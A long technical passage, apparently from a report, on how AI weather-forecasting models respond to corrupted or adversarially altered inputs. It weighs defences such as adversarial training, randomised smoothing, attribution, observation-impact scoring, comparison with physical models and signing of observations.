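Random noise shows how a model handles a badly damaged input, although it cannot reveal the worst pattern. The 2026 benchmark *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* added noise as large as each variable's normal variation, or about 20 °C at every point for two-metre temperature. The difference between the noisy and clean forecasts typically fell at first, as the models removed some of the noise, and then rose as the two forecasts developed different weather. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but settled on unrealistic maps. With noise ten times as strong, SFNO's forecasts diverged rapidly, while Aurora's error still levelled off.

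Aurora produced realistic weather when researchers started it from a picture of a cat. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Shen (2025) likewise found that FourCastNetv2 turned completely random starting values into smooth, coherent forecasts within a few steps.

This stability is dangerous because a forecast can look realistic even when the starting data are unsound. The cat contained no information about the weather, so the forecast could not have been right, yet the maps looked normal. If a data feed failed and sent such a model nonsense, a forecaster looking at day 5 might see nothing wrong, so the centre has to check the input itself.

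The benchmark also revealed weak points in inputs other than instrument readings. Aurora and AIFS receive the date as an input. When the researchers gave them January weather with a June date, both models' forecasts moved to June conditions within days. Corrupting only Aurora's fixed maps of land, soil and terrain ruined its forecasts. These inputs are easy to protect because a forecasting centre knows the date and can compare the fixed maps with a stored copy.

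### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In the simplest version, developers train on clean data, calculate the most damaging changes to some of the inputs, and train further on those altered inputs with the correct outcomes as targets. As the model changes, they calculate new attacks. In symbols, they look for the model f that

minimises, over f, the maximum over allowed changes a of the error of f(y + a)

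Anand and Pappas did this for a state-space forecaster, which carries a compact summary of the past forward in time. They allowed any change that an autoencoder would not flag. The table gives the average errors in each dataset's own units.

| Data | Training | Error, clean input | Error, attacked input | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | Ordinary | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0572 |
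| | Adversarial | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.0528 |
| River flow | Ordinary | 10.62 | 12.06 | 1.44 |
| | Adversarial | 7.35 | 10.10 | 2.75 |
| US births | Ordinary | 379.1 | 380.3 | 1.2 |
| | Adversarial | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.1 |

The traffic model shows the usual trade-off, with 5% lower error under attack and 6% higher error on clean data. The gain is small, since the model's error still rises fivefold under attack. The attack hardly affected the births model, so a defense could make little difference there.

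The river-flow result looks best but is the hardest to interpret. The error under attack fell by 16%, but the error on clean data fell by 31%, so the damage from the attack nearly doubled. The extra training seems to have improved a poorly fitted model without making it less sensitive to the attack. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model the same amount of extra training on clean data.

An older study of wind power, *Targeted adversarial attacks on wind power forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger benefit. It scored models from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), based on how much an attack damaged the forecast and how close the attack came to its goal. An LSTM that predicted the output of single wind farms scored above 0.78 without special training. A network that predicted output for the whole of Germany from weather maps scored below 0.10,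 and adversarial training raised this to more than 0.46. The gap between the two models fits the earlier arithmetic, since a map gives an attacker many more values to push in the same direction.

A global weather model has far more values, and training it this way would take a lot of computing. Ueyama and colleagues needed 100 forward and 100 backward passes through GenCast's network to calculate one attack. An ordinary training step takes about one of each, so training on such attacks throughout would take roughly a hundred times as much computing. Developers could use weaker attacks or limit the method to a short final phase of training, as Anand and Pappas did.

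The choice of training attacks matters as much as the computation they require. If the attacks change grid values freely, the model can learn to ignore patterns that never occur in nature, with little loss of accuracy. But changes that pass through data assimilation look natural, and training the model to ignore them would also train it to ignore the corrections that real observations make to the background.

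### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training protects against the kinds of attack that developers thought of. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee against every change up to a stated size, and randomised smoothing is a way to get one without knowing how the model works. The user adds random noise e to the input, runs the model, repeats this many times and takes the average:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where each value in e has standard deviation σ

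Two inputs that lie close together produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy inputs, so their averages cannot differ much. Zhang and Frank turned this into a formula for numerical outputs. If C is the variance of the model's output under the noise, then the smoothed forecast moves by less than τ for every change smaller than

R = σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C))

Suppose that a model predicts tomorrow's temperature, and that we add noise of 0.1 °C to each input. The forecasts then vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so C = 1. For a tolerance of 2 °C,

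R = 0.1 × √(ln 5) ≈ 0.127 °C

The guarantee also applies when a centre has only the received input, which may have been altered. If the clean input is within 0.127 °C of the received input, the clean forecast is within 2 °C of the one the centre calculated.

The formula allows for the worst possible model with that variance. Zhang and Frank tighten it by also measuring the slope of the smoothed forecast. In our example, this adds at most 10% to the radius. With a stricter tolerance of 0.5 °C, it raises the radius more, from 0.047 °C to as much as 0.080 °C if the slope is zero. They tested their method on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits.

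The catch is that R limits the total change, the square root of the sum of squares over all inputs. An attacker who changes one thermometer can use the whole 0.127 °C there. If the attacker spreads the change over ten million values, as in GenCast's input, the guarantee covers only 0.00004 °C for each. The attack on GenCast changed values by up to 7% of the background error, which adds up to

0.07 × √10,000,000 ≈ 221 background errors

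With the same ratio of tolerance to variance, covering this would require adding noise of about 174 background errors to every value, which would hide the weather in the data. A larger tolerance hardly helps, because the logarithm grows slowly. Even if τ²/C were 10,000, the radius would be only about three times the noise.

Short time series need much less noise. Anand and Pappas's electricity forecaster uses 84 past readings. If an attacker shifts every reading by 1 kW, the total is √84 ≈ 9.2 kW, and noise of about 7 kW per reading would cover it, at the same ratio as before. That may well be acceptable for a customer whose forecasts are typically wrong by 46 kW.

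The radius can be calculated from a modest number of runs. With 51 noisy runs, which is the size of ECMWF's AI ensemble, the 95% upper limit for C is about 1.4 times the measured value if the outputs are normally distributed. Using that limit lowers the radius in our example from 0.127 to 0.115 °C. A map needs a separate calculation for each place, but all of them can use the same runs.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. If a third of the noisy runs predict a storm with 30 m/s winds in a town and the rest predict 10 m/s, the smoothed forecast is about 17 m/s, which none of the runs predicted. Models also handle the added noise badly if they weren't trained on it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed image classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason, and that training on noisy examples helps.

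*TrajRS* (2026) applies smoothing to forecasts of pedestrians' paths. It certifies that a predicted path stays within a safe distance of the true one, which is closer to what users care about than staying near the model's own forecast. But the calculation needs the true path, so it can certify forecasts only in tests on past cases, not as they are made.

### Cleaning the input with a generative model

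Input purification is meant to remove an attack before the forecast begins. The defender adds noise to the input, and a generative model, such as a diffusion model, reconstructs a plausible clean version for the forecast model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the same method for image classifiers, where it also reduces the harm from smoothing because the classifier no longer receives noisy images. Tokgoz and colleagues cite a version for classifying events in power systems. There seems to be no published test of purification for weather or energy forecasts.

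Being a diffusion model did not protect GenCast, because it treats the current state of the atmosphere as correct. A purifier would also have to allow for errors in that state.

The added noise removes less of the attack than its size suggests. Noise of one background error is about 14 times as large as the attack at each value, yet the attack's full pattern still adds up to 221 standard deviations over ten million values. The generative model has to remove that pattern by detecting that it does not look like weather. In the earlier example of two thermometers that nearly always warm together, a purifier would turn a false change of (4, 0) into (2, 2), which removes the mismatch but leaves both readings 2 °C too warm. It would leave a matching false change to both readings as it was.

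Purification can therefore remove much of the artificial sensitivity, which seems to give the known attacks most of their power. It could also smooth away a real small storm of a kind that was rare in the training data. Any test should include real extreme weather and an attacker who knows about the purifier.

### Averaging over ensembles

Weather centres already do something close to smoothing. The *Pangu-Weather* paper (2022) describes an ensemble that adds disturbances to the starting state, runs the model from each version and averages the results. This is the same operation as randomised smoothing, but nobody calculated a guarantee.

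Averaging ensemble members reduces errors that differ between them. If 51 members each have an independent error of 1 °C, the error of their average is 1/√51 ≈ 0.14 °C. But an altered observation in the shared analysis shifts every member in the same direction. If it makes each of them 2 °C too warm, the average is also 2 °C too warm. The spread between members may not change, so the ensemble can have a small spread around a wrong value. Imgrund and colleagues' attack moved GenCast's forecasts even though the model uses fresh random noise in every run.

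Changing how a centre perturbs the starting states probably won't help much. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025), the perturbation method explained 30 to 50% of the differences in ensemble spread after one day for temperature, wind and rain. It had little effect on the accuracy of the ensemble average, which depended almost entirely on the choice of model.

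### Global weather models at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a global weather model with adversarial training or a certificate of robustness. Arif and colleagues call for robust safeguards after their attack on FourCastNet but do not supply a hardened version of the model. Aurora's ability to remove noise is the closest thing to a built-in defence, but it has no guarantee.

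Adversarial training looks more practical than smoothing, which cannot cover changes spread over millions of values. A convincing trial would briefly train an existing model on attacks that pass through data assimilation and quality control. It would then measure the damage from new attacks, the accuracy on ordinary days, and the accuracy on storms that developed from small features in the analysis. If the model resisted attacks better but forecast those storms less accurately, it would have lost sensitivity that its forecasts need.

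## Tracing a forecast back to its observations

Suppose a utility's model predicts a much hotter day than it did an hour ago. Before buying power for that day, the staff would want to know which readings caused the change, so they could check those thermometers first. Attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to a particular output. A high score is a reason to recheck a reading, though the reading may turn out to be correct.

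### A forecast from three stations

Take a model that predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's readings at three stations:

f = 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.3c

Station A is the faulty thermometer, which reads 22 °C where the background is 18 °C. Stations B and C correctly read 19 and 17 °C, and the background matches both readings. The forecast is 19 °C. The normal temperature for the date is 16 °C at all three stations.

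| Station | Gradient | Reading × gradient (°C) | Shapley value against normal (°C) | Shapley value against background (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | – | 19.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

In this example, the gradients that an attacker uses to choose which readings to alter are the stations' weights. They show that an error at station B would harm the forecast most. But because the model is linear, the gradients are the same every day, so they can't be used to identify today's faulty reading.

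Multiplying each reading by its gradient divides the whole forecast among the stations. Layer-wise relevance propagation similarly divides a neural network's output among its inputs. It works backward one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. In a single-layer model like this one, both methods give the same numbers.

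Shapley values, from game theory, divide the difference between the forecast and a baseline forecast among the inputs. The calculation starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs one by one to their actual readings, and measures how much the forecast changes each time. It then averages each input's effect over all possible orders. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its reading and its baseline value.

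The choice of baseline determines which station looks suspicious. When the readings are compared with normal temperatures, station B contributes most, although its reading is correct. Station A accounts for the whole difference when they are compared with the background. Multiplying readings by gradients also involves a baseline, because it measures every reading from zero. If the model used kelvin instead of degrees Celsius, station A's share of the forecast would fall from 23% to 20% even though the weather was the same. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) suggest asking why the wind is 10 m/s rather than a local reference value of 5 m/s. The background is usually the most useful baseline for checking data.

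With a nonlinear model, part of a forecast error can be attributed to a correct observation. Suppose the model adds another 3 °C whenever stations A and B both read above 18 °C, and only one of them is faulty. If we start from normal temperatures and switch the stations to their actual readings one at a time, the second switch triggers the extra warming. Averaged over both orders, each station is assigned 1.5 °C, so half of the extra warming is attributed to the station that was right.

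Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three stations need 8 combinations of baseline and actual values, but 30 stations need more than a billion, so software usually tests a random sample of them. Many combinations could never occur, such as 22 °C at one station and 16 °C at another on the same street. Mahendran and colleagues warn that methods of this kind give weight to physically impossible inputs when the real inputs are strongly related, as weather data are.

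### When the forecast is a map

These methods explain a single number, but a weather model produces millions. The user must therefore first choose one output or combine several into one number, for example by taking their mean (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*).

A poor choice of output can hide the effect the user is looking for. Suppose a false reading moves a forecast storm from one town to the next, lowering the rain in the first by 40 mm and raising it in the second by the same amount. The mean over both towns doesn't change, so an attribution for the mean gives the false reading a score of zero. Higgs and colleagues calculate a separate score for each output and add up the absolute values, which avoids the cancellation but no longer shows whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. Someone investigating a surprising forecast can usually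 do better by choosing the surprising number itself, such as tomorrow's rain in the second town.

With a model like AIFS, attribution traces the forecast back only to the grid values of the analysis. Tracing it to an instrument also requires the gain K. If the forecast rises by 0.6 °C for each degree added to the analysis and K is 0.5, the forecast rises by 0.3 °C for each degree added to the instrument's reading. A direct-observation model doesn't need this step because its inputs are the observations.

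### Accurate forecasts with unphysical sensitivities

Higgs and colleagues tested several methods for explaining forecasts on a network that had learned Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the physically correct explanation for comparison. The explanations obtained from the network could be furthest from the correct ones in the situations where it forecast best.

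In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four networks of different designs on the same simulations and compared the networks' gradients with the simulation's. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the network with the most accurate forecasts scored about 0.8, the second most accurate about 0.3, the third about 0.5 and the least accurate about 0.3.

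When the researchers changed the inputs slightly, however, each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. The gradients correctly described networks that had learned the wrong dependencies. That is good enough for tracing a surprising forecast, since the aim is to find what influenced this model's output, even if the real atmosphere would have reacted differently. But a meteorologist may dismiss an implausible explanation as a failure of the method when it correctly describes a fault in the model.

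### Scoring observations after the event

Weather centres developed tools for judging observations well before AI models. The most direct is a data-denial experiment, which repeats weeks of assimilation and forecasts without one type of observation. Doing this for each observation separately would take too much computing. Since 2004, centres have been able to estimate every observation's effect on forecast error at once, with a method called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI).

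The method compares two forecasts for the same time, one from before the new observations and one from after. Let their errors be e_b and e_a. The change in squared error is

e_a² − e_b² = (e_a − e_b)(e_a + e_b)

In our one-station example, if the weather stays constant, the two forecasts differ by K times the departure, so

impact = (y − x_b) × K(e_a + e_b)

A negative impact means that the reading reduced the error. With a background of 18 °C, a reading of 22 °C and an analysis of 20 °C, the result depends on what the temperature turns out to have been:

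| True temperature (°C) | Error before, e_b | Error after, e_a | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | +2 | +4 (harmful) |
| 19 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 20 | −2 | 0 | −4 (helpful) |
| 22 | −4 | −2 | −12 (helpful) |

In the third row, the reading is 2 °C too warm but still gets a good score, because the background was 2 °C too cold and the two errors cancelled. The score measures how useful a reading was in combination with this background, so a wrong reading can score well.

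With many observations, the total splits into one term for each, namely its departure times a sensitivity. Calculating the sensitivities originally required the gradient of the physical forecast model. A later version, EFSO, estimates them from an ensemble. If the members that are warmer at our station also have stronger winds over Ireland six hours later, the method infers that the station's reading affects the Irish forecast. As Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2026), in *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations*, set it out, the list of sensitivities is

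s = R⁻¹Y Zᵀ C(e_a + e_b)

where R holds the variances of the observation errors, C weights the different weather variables, and Y and Z hold the members' scaled deviations from their mean, at the instruments and in the later forecast. A small ensemble also contains accidental correlations between distant places, so the software reduces the influence of observations far from the point in question.

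Many sound observations are scored as harmful because random errors in the readings often point the wrong way. In our example, with errors of 1 °C in both the reading and the background and the correct gain of 0.5, a sound reading moves the analysis away from the truth 35% of the time. For a thermometer with an error of 3 °C and its correct gain of 0.1, this happens 45% of the time. A single harmful score is therefore very weak evidence of a fault.

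Readings from a lasting fault can score well because centres seldom know the true temperature and usually use a later analysis in its place. Suppose the isolated thermometer stays at 22 °C when the true temperature is 18 °C. As calculated earlier, the next analysis is 21 °C. Relative to that analysis, the errors before and after the first false reading is used are −3 and −1, so the reading gets an impact of −8, which counts as helpful. Now suppose a new, accurate station reports 18 °C when the background has already risen to 20 °C. It pulls the analysis down to 19 °C, further from a later analysis of 21 °C, and gets an impact of +3. A rule that removed observations scored as harmful would therefore reject the accurate station while keeping the faulty thermometer.

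An observation's impact score also depends on which other observations were available. The review *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) describes these methods as measuring an observation's contribution within a system that uses all the others. Two identical thermometers side by side may therefore each seem unimportant, although losing both would matter.

Kawasaki and Kotsuki offer a shortcut for people who have new observations but cannot run the forecast model, such as a company with its own weather stations. It recombines an existing ensemble forecast. In a toy atmosphere with 40 variables, the scores were close to those of the full method as long as small changes had roughly proportional effects. When they removed the harmful observations, the recombined forecasts were about as accurate as rerun ones for up to two days ahead. They recommend the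 shortcut only as a first assessment.

### Proactive quality control

*Proactive QC* (Hotta, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed using impact scores to reject observations. The method runs the usual assimilation, waits six hours for the next analysis, and looks for regions where the latest forecast was unusually poor and worse than the one before it. It then calculates each observation's impact on the forecast in those regions, removes the harmful observations and repeats the earlier analysis without them.

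This check uses information from the extra six hours, which the usual checks lack. In one Arctic case from February 2012, satellite wind measurements had passed normal quality control and mostly agreed with the analysis. Only the later observations showed that the wind measurements had made the forecast worse.

The researchers tested the method on a lower-resolution version of the American global forecasting system, with data from January and February 2012. They found about 200 possible forecast failures and chose the 20 with the largest estimated benefit. For each, they compared several rules for removing observations. Removing everything from the types of instrument that had done harm overall improved the forecast in some areas but worsened it in others. A more selective rule removed only the harmful observations from those types, at most about 1% of all the data.

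With the selective rule, the 24-hour forecast improved in 18 of the 20 cases. In seven cases, the error in the most improved area fell by more than 30%, and in the Arctic case it fell by 48%. Averaged over the middle and high latitudes of the hemisphere, the gain was never much more than 2%. In the other two cases, the forecast was 0.2% and 0.4% worse on average, and in one of them the error in a small area rose by 81%.

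The improvements probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Hotta and colleagues point out that the test cases were exceptionally bad forecasts, so almost any change to the starting state would be likely to bring them closer to normal quality. The seven biggest successes all involved winds from the MODIS satellite instrument. This suggests a real problem with those data or with how the system used them, but the scores could not show which. The researchers list six possible reasons for a harmful score, from faulty instruments to errors in the forecast model. Over the month, only 53% of observations helped the six-hour forecast and 51% helped the 24-hour one.

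Chen and Kalnay (2020), in *Proactive Quality Control*, ran the method continuously on about a month of 2008 data instead of on selected failures. A centre can't wait six hours before issuing a forecast, so in their set-up it issues the forecast on time and corrects the earlier analysis afterwards. The corrected analysis gives a better background for the next forecast, and the improvements build up.

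This delayed benefit was the larger one. Earlier corrections reduced forecast errors in the northern hemisphere by 13% or more. Also using future data to correct the latest analysis would have added less than 5%. At most lead times, the method gained more than 12 hours, so a three-and-a-half-day forecast was about as good as the old three-day forecast. The gain disappeared after about ten days. Removing only the most harmful 10% of observations achieved most of the improvement, and removing about half of all observations did little better than removing 30%.

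Chen and Kalnay acknowledge that half of the observations are unlikely to have been faulty. They suggest that part of the gain came from choosing observations by how well they fit the next analysis, which brings information from later observations into the earlier analysis and would help even if every instrument worked. The improvement could be much smaller at a modern centre, because their model was coarse and did not use the raw satellite radiation measurements that make up most of the data there.

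### What the scores revealed about GraphDOP

Laloyaux and colleagues applied these tools to a version of GraphDOP, ECMWF's direct-observation model, that was trained on data from fewer instruments. Unlike a physical model, GraphDOP needs no separately written program to calculate gradients.

The gradients made meteorological sense. For a temperature forecast on Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most influential satellite readings lay to the west, where the island's weather usually comes from. In November 2022, the remains of Hurricane Martin reached Ireland as a strong storm. GraphDOP's one-day forecast of the pressure there depended mainly on humidity readings just west of Ireland, near where the storm was at the time. For the two- and three-day forecasts, the influential readings were further west.

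They then calculated impact scores for January and February 2023. Most types of data reduced the 12-hour forecast error. On ATMS, an American microwave instrument, channels 1 and 22 reduced the error most, but channels 4 and 17 increased it. Channels 4 and 17 both receive a mixture of radiation from the surface and the air, which may be hard for the model to separate. Laloyaux and colleagues do not conclude that either channel was faulty.

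Temperature readings from northern Canada show how a model's error can make good data look bad. GraphDOP was a few tenths of a degree too cold there. Readings colder than its forecast made this bias worse, so they tended to get harmful scores, while warmer readings tended to get helpful ones. A centre that rejected observations based on these scores would remove correct cold readings and keep some that were too warm.

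Impact scores generally grow with the size of the departure, but in GraphDOP they shrank for the very largest departures. This would happen if the network had learned to give extreme readings less weight, as a network trained on faulty data can, but the researchers did not test that explanation. If it is right, a wildly false reading could have a low score because the model had already given it little weight.

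Laloyaux and colleagues proposed using the scores to check observations as they arrive, but wrote that the effect on forecasts had "not been explored yet".

### Can an explanation expose tampering?

There is little direct evidence that tracing a forecast back to its observations can identify false readings. Hotta and colleagues, Chen and Kalnay, and Laloyaux and colleagues all used ordinary weather data, in which nobody knew which readings were false, so their results include no detection rates. Chen and Kalnay published the closest test in 2019, using a toy model of the atmosphere. They introduced several kinds of flaw into the forecasting system, and proactive quality control improved the results only when the flaw was in the observations. This suggests that the method can remove the effects of bad data, but the flaws were not designed to avoid detection.

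The easiest case is a single altered reading. With the background as the baseline, station A's contribution in the three-station forecast is its departure times its weight. The background check already provides the departure, so tracing adds only the weight. The weight can still be useful when there are too many alarms to investigate. Of the 630 false alarms a day in the earlier example, perhaps a handful would noticeably affect tomorrow's forecast for a particular city, and staff could check those first.

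Attributions can be unstable, though. Suppose a model uses the higher of two stations' readings, 22.0 and 21.9 °C. The gradient is 1 for the first station and 0 for the second. If the second reading rises by 0.2 °C, the forecast rises by only 0.1 °C, but the gradients swap and the second station now appears solely responsible. Neural networks contain many such switches. Mahendran and colleagues note that small input changes can completely alter an explanation while hardly affecting the forecast, and that two models given the same data can have very different explanations.

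An attacker can exploit this instability. Mahendran and colleagues describe attacks that change a prediction while keeping its explanation the same, and others that change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. To hide a false reading, an attacker could add the change in the explanation to the attack's objective, just as they would add a detector's score. An attack that changes only the explanation could send technicians to inspect a working station. Publishing explanations may also help attackers, since the gradient shows which readings affect the forecast most and are therefore most worth changing.

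The attacks on weather models are harder to trace because they spread the change over a very large number of inputs. In the earlier example, an attacker moved the forecast by 10 °C by changing each of 10,000 inputs by only 0.1 °C. A perfectly accurate attribution would give each input a contribution of 0.001 °C, so no input would stand out. The scores would add up to the same 10 °C change that had already made people suspicious.

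Adding up the scores by owner, satellite or data line could reveal more. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 inputs pass through one relay computer. If their errors are random and independent, their combined effect on the forecast is typically

0.01 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.01 °C

If an attacker alters those 100 inputs so that they all push the forecast the same way, the effect is the 0.1 °C calculated earlier, ten times as large. The group then stands out even though no single input does. But correct readings from a relay that serves only one region would look just as suspicious if they revealed a storm missing from the background.

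## Safeguards outside the model: second forecasts, trusted sources and human checks

Attribution can identify the readings that raised a forecast, but it can't establish whether they are true. Checking them requires evidence from outside the model, such as a second forecast, another instrument or a person who inspects the thermometer.

### Comparison with a physics-based forecast

A centre could run its physical model whenever the AI model predicts an extreme, and issue a warning only if the two agree. Imgrund and colleagues object that this check misses an extreme that has been hidden from the AI model's forecast. When they removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from GenCast's forecast, nothing extreme remained in the target area to trigger a check. They also point out that a disagreement between the models does not show which one is wrong.

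Running a global physical model to check only extreme forecasts would save a global centre little computing, because the model needs as much computing for one city as for all of them. If the centre monitors 1,000 cities and each has an extreme forecast once a year on average, about three cities a day will trigger the check.

Comparing every forecast answers the first objection. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model, so the comparison takes it little more work than subtracting one map from another. An organisation with only an AI model would have to run a physical forecast as well. ECMWF estimates that its AI ensemble uses about a thousandth of the energy of its physical system. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that NOAA's AIGFS needs up to 99.7% less computing power than the physical forecast, which means the physical forecast needs up to about 330 times as much.

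Part of ECMWF's thousandfold gap comes from grid spacing, which is 31 km in the AI ensemble and 9 km in the physical one. The computing a physical model needs grows roughly with the cube of the horizontal resolution, because a finer grid needs more points in two directions and shorter time steps. A physical ensemble at 31 km would need about (31/9)³ ≈ 41 times less computing, which is still about 25 times as much as the AI ensemble needs. But it would poorly represent small, violent storms, which an attacker might want to hide.

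How much the comparison catches depends on where the false data enter, because the two models usually share an analysis.

| Where the false data enter | AI forecast | Physical forecast | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heated thermometer warms the shared analysis | Too warm | Too warm | Small |
| The shared analysis contains a false pattern that the real atmosphere would amplify | Moves | Moves | Small |
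| The shared analysis contains a false pattern that only the AI model amplifies | Moves | Hardly moves | Large |
| Someone alters the AI model's own copy of the analysis | Moves | Stays the same | Large |
| Someone alters the AI model's training data | Wrong in some situations | Stays the same | Large in those situations |

The comparison therefore works best against attacks that exploit artificial sensitivity, which seems to account for much of the effect of the published attacks. It can hardly detect false observations that look like real weather. An attacker who wants to corrupt both forecasts needs a change that both models amplify. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physical models infeasible because they require so much computing. That may be too strong, since ECMWF calculates fast-growing patterns for its own physical ensemble, but few outsiders could do the same.

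The shared analysis makes changes that affect only the AI model easier to detect. Suppose that both models' two-day temperature forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the errors are independent, the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8 °C. If the shared analysis gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, they partly cancel and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 2 °C. A false shift of 6 °C in the AI forecast is then 3 standard deviations instead of 2.1.

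The staff time needed to check alarms may be the larger burden. Comparing forecasts for 1,000 cities on each of the next ten days, twice a day, takes 20,000 comparisons a day. If the differences were normally distributed, a limit of 3 standard deviations would produce about 54 false alarms a day. Real forecast differences probably have heavier tails, which would produce more.

To find out which forecast is wrong, a centre could rerun both from another centre's analysis, which takes only minutes for the AI model. If the predicted storm disappears from the AI forecast but the physical forecast changes little, the AI model is probably overreacting to something in the first analysis. Nobody seems to have tested this as a defence, and it could mislead. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes tests before the May change in which ECMWF started five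 AI models from its upgraded analyses. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as they had with the old analyses, but GraphCast, Aurora and the first version of AIFS got worse. These three had received a final round of training that improves forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact kind of analysis it starts from. GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, which someone unaware of the upgrade might have mistaken for tampering.

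A forecast from another centre is a better check than one from another model that starts from the same analysis. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list operational AI models at the German and Canadian weather services and at NOAA, whose AI ensemble starts from NOAA's own initial conditions. But NOAA and ECMWF use data from many of the same satellites, so one false data stream could reach both.

Combining AI and physical forecasts can hide disagreement between them. NOAA's hybrid ensemble is half AI and half physical forecasts, and ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that it consistently beat both halves in initial tests. If false data warm the AI half by 5 °C, the hybrid average warms by 2.5 °C. If each half has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the standard deviation of the full ensemble rises only to 3.2 °C. This looks like an ordinary uncertain forecast,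 so staff should also compare the two halves directly.

Physical forecasts can serve as a check only if someone keeps running them. Mukunda, in *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, argues that weather services are starting to retire their expensive physics-based systems. A post on the climate-science blog RealClimate (2026) expresses the fear that administrators will replace traditional methods to cut costs. But a spokesperson for the US National Weather Service told CBS News that the new AI models are not meant to replace the traditional ones. ECMWF wrote in its spring 2026 newsletter that it does not aim to replace physical modelling, and it upgraded its physical system on the same day as AIFS. Companies that have never owned a physical model are more likely to forecast without one.

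### Securing the path from instrument to centre

A second instrument is independent only if the same fault or intruder can't reach both. Two thermometers in the same instrument shelter don't meet this condition, but one a few kilometres away with a different owner and data line comes much closer. Cuts to observing networks leave fewer pairs of independent instruments. An entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI incidents, *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts* (2026), classes the US cuts as a hazard because they may make AI forecasts worse, but it reports no actual harm.

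Security at weather stations can prevent tampering before a false reading is recorded. Someone may have held a heater to the thermometer screen at Charles de Gaulle airport. A camera could record this, but a switch on the screen's door would not detect hot air blown through the slats. Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, call for continuous monitoring of stations to deter tampering. Monitoring the thousands of remote stations would be expensive, so priority could go to stations whose readings are used to settle bets or that have no close neighbours.

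A digital signature protects the report after it leaves the station. The station's computer calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the forecasting centre checks the code with a matching public key. If an intruder on a relay computer changes 18 °C to 22 °C, the check fails. The signed message must include the time and a serial number, because otherwise an intruder could resend an old report with a valid signature. WIS2 notifications have a field for a plain checksum, but this gives much less protection because anyone who can alter both the data and the notification can calculate a new one.

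Signing observations takes little computing power. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so signing each of ECMWF's 800 million daily observations separately would add about 51 gigabytes a day. One processor core can check roughly 10,000 signatures a second, so it could check a day's signatures in about 22 hours. The actual load would be smaller because satellite data arrive in large files, and one signature could cover a whole file. The hard part is giving keys to old stations in nearly 200 countries, keeping the keys secret and replacing them after a theft.

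When a national service converts a station's report to a new format, the original signature no longer matches. The service then has to sign the new version and keep the old one, so that others can trace the value back to its source. A record of origin would list the instrument, its owner and every computer that handled the report. It would also help with the statistical checks in earlier sections, which work better if the centre knows which stations share a relay. If someone later finds an intruder on that relay, the centre can use the record to remove everything that passed through it, including from training data.

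Little public information exists on how well weather services protect observations during transmission. Mahendran and colleagues recommend access controls, encrypted processing of satellite data and protection of the supercomputers. They describe ECMWF's approach as "defence in depth", with several layers of protection and a network split into zones so that staff can control and monitor traffic. They don't describe a signature that stays with an observation from the instrument to the analysis.

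Even a perfect signature shows only who sent a value. If someone heats a thermometer, its false reading will still have a valid signature. Mahendran and colleagues think it conceivable that a state would manipulate its own weather satellites. Those data would also have valid signatures.

### Using only trusted sources

A centre that fears such a state can stop using its data. Imgrund and colleagues consider restricting forecasts to trusted sources, but this would reduce accuracy. A simple calculation gives an idea of the loss. Take the 49 American, 14 European and 3 Chinese satellites they count, and suppose that each gives an independent estimate of the same temperature with an error of 5 °C. With a background error of 1 °C, an analysis from n satellites has an error of

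1/√(1 + n/25) °C

| Satellites in use | Analysis error (°C) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All 66 | 0.52 | – |
| Without the Chinese ones | 0.53 | 2% |
| Only the American ones | 0.58 | 11% |
| Only the European ones | 0.80 | 53% |

Real satellites differ greatly in value, and a worse analysis would also give a worse background next time, so the true losses could be larger. Still, the calculation shows that excluding a minor supplier reduces accuracy only slightly, while a European centre that trusted only European satellites would lose much more. ECMWF's experiments with withheld data suggest that AI forecasts may suffer more than physical ones.

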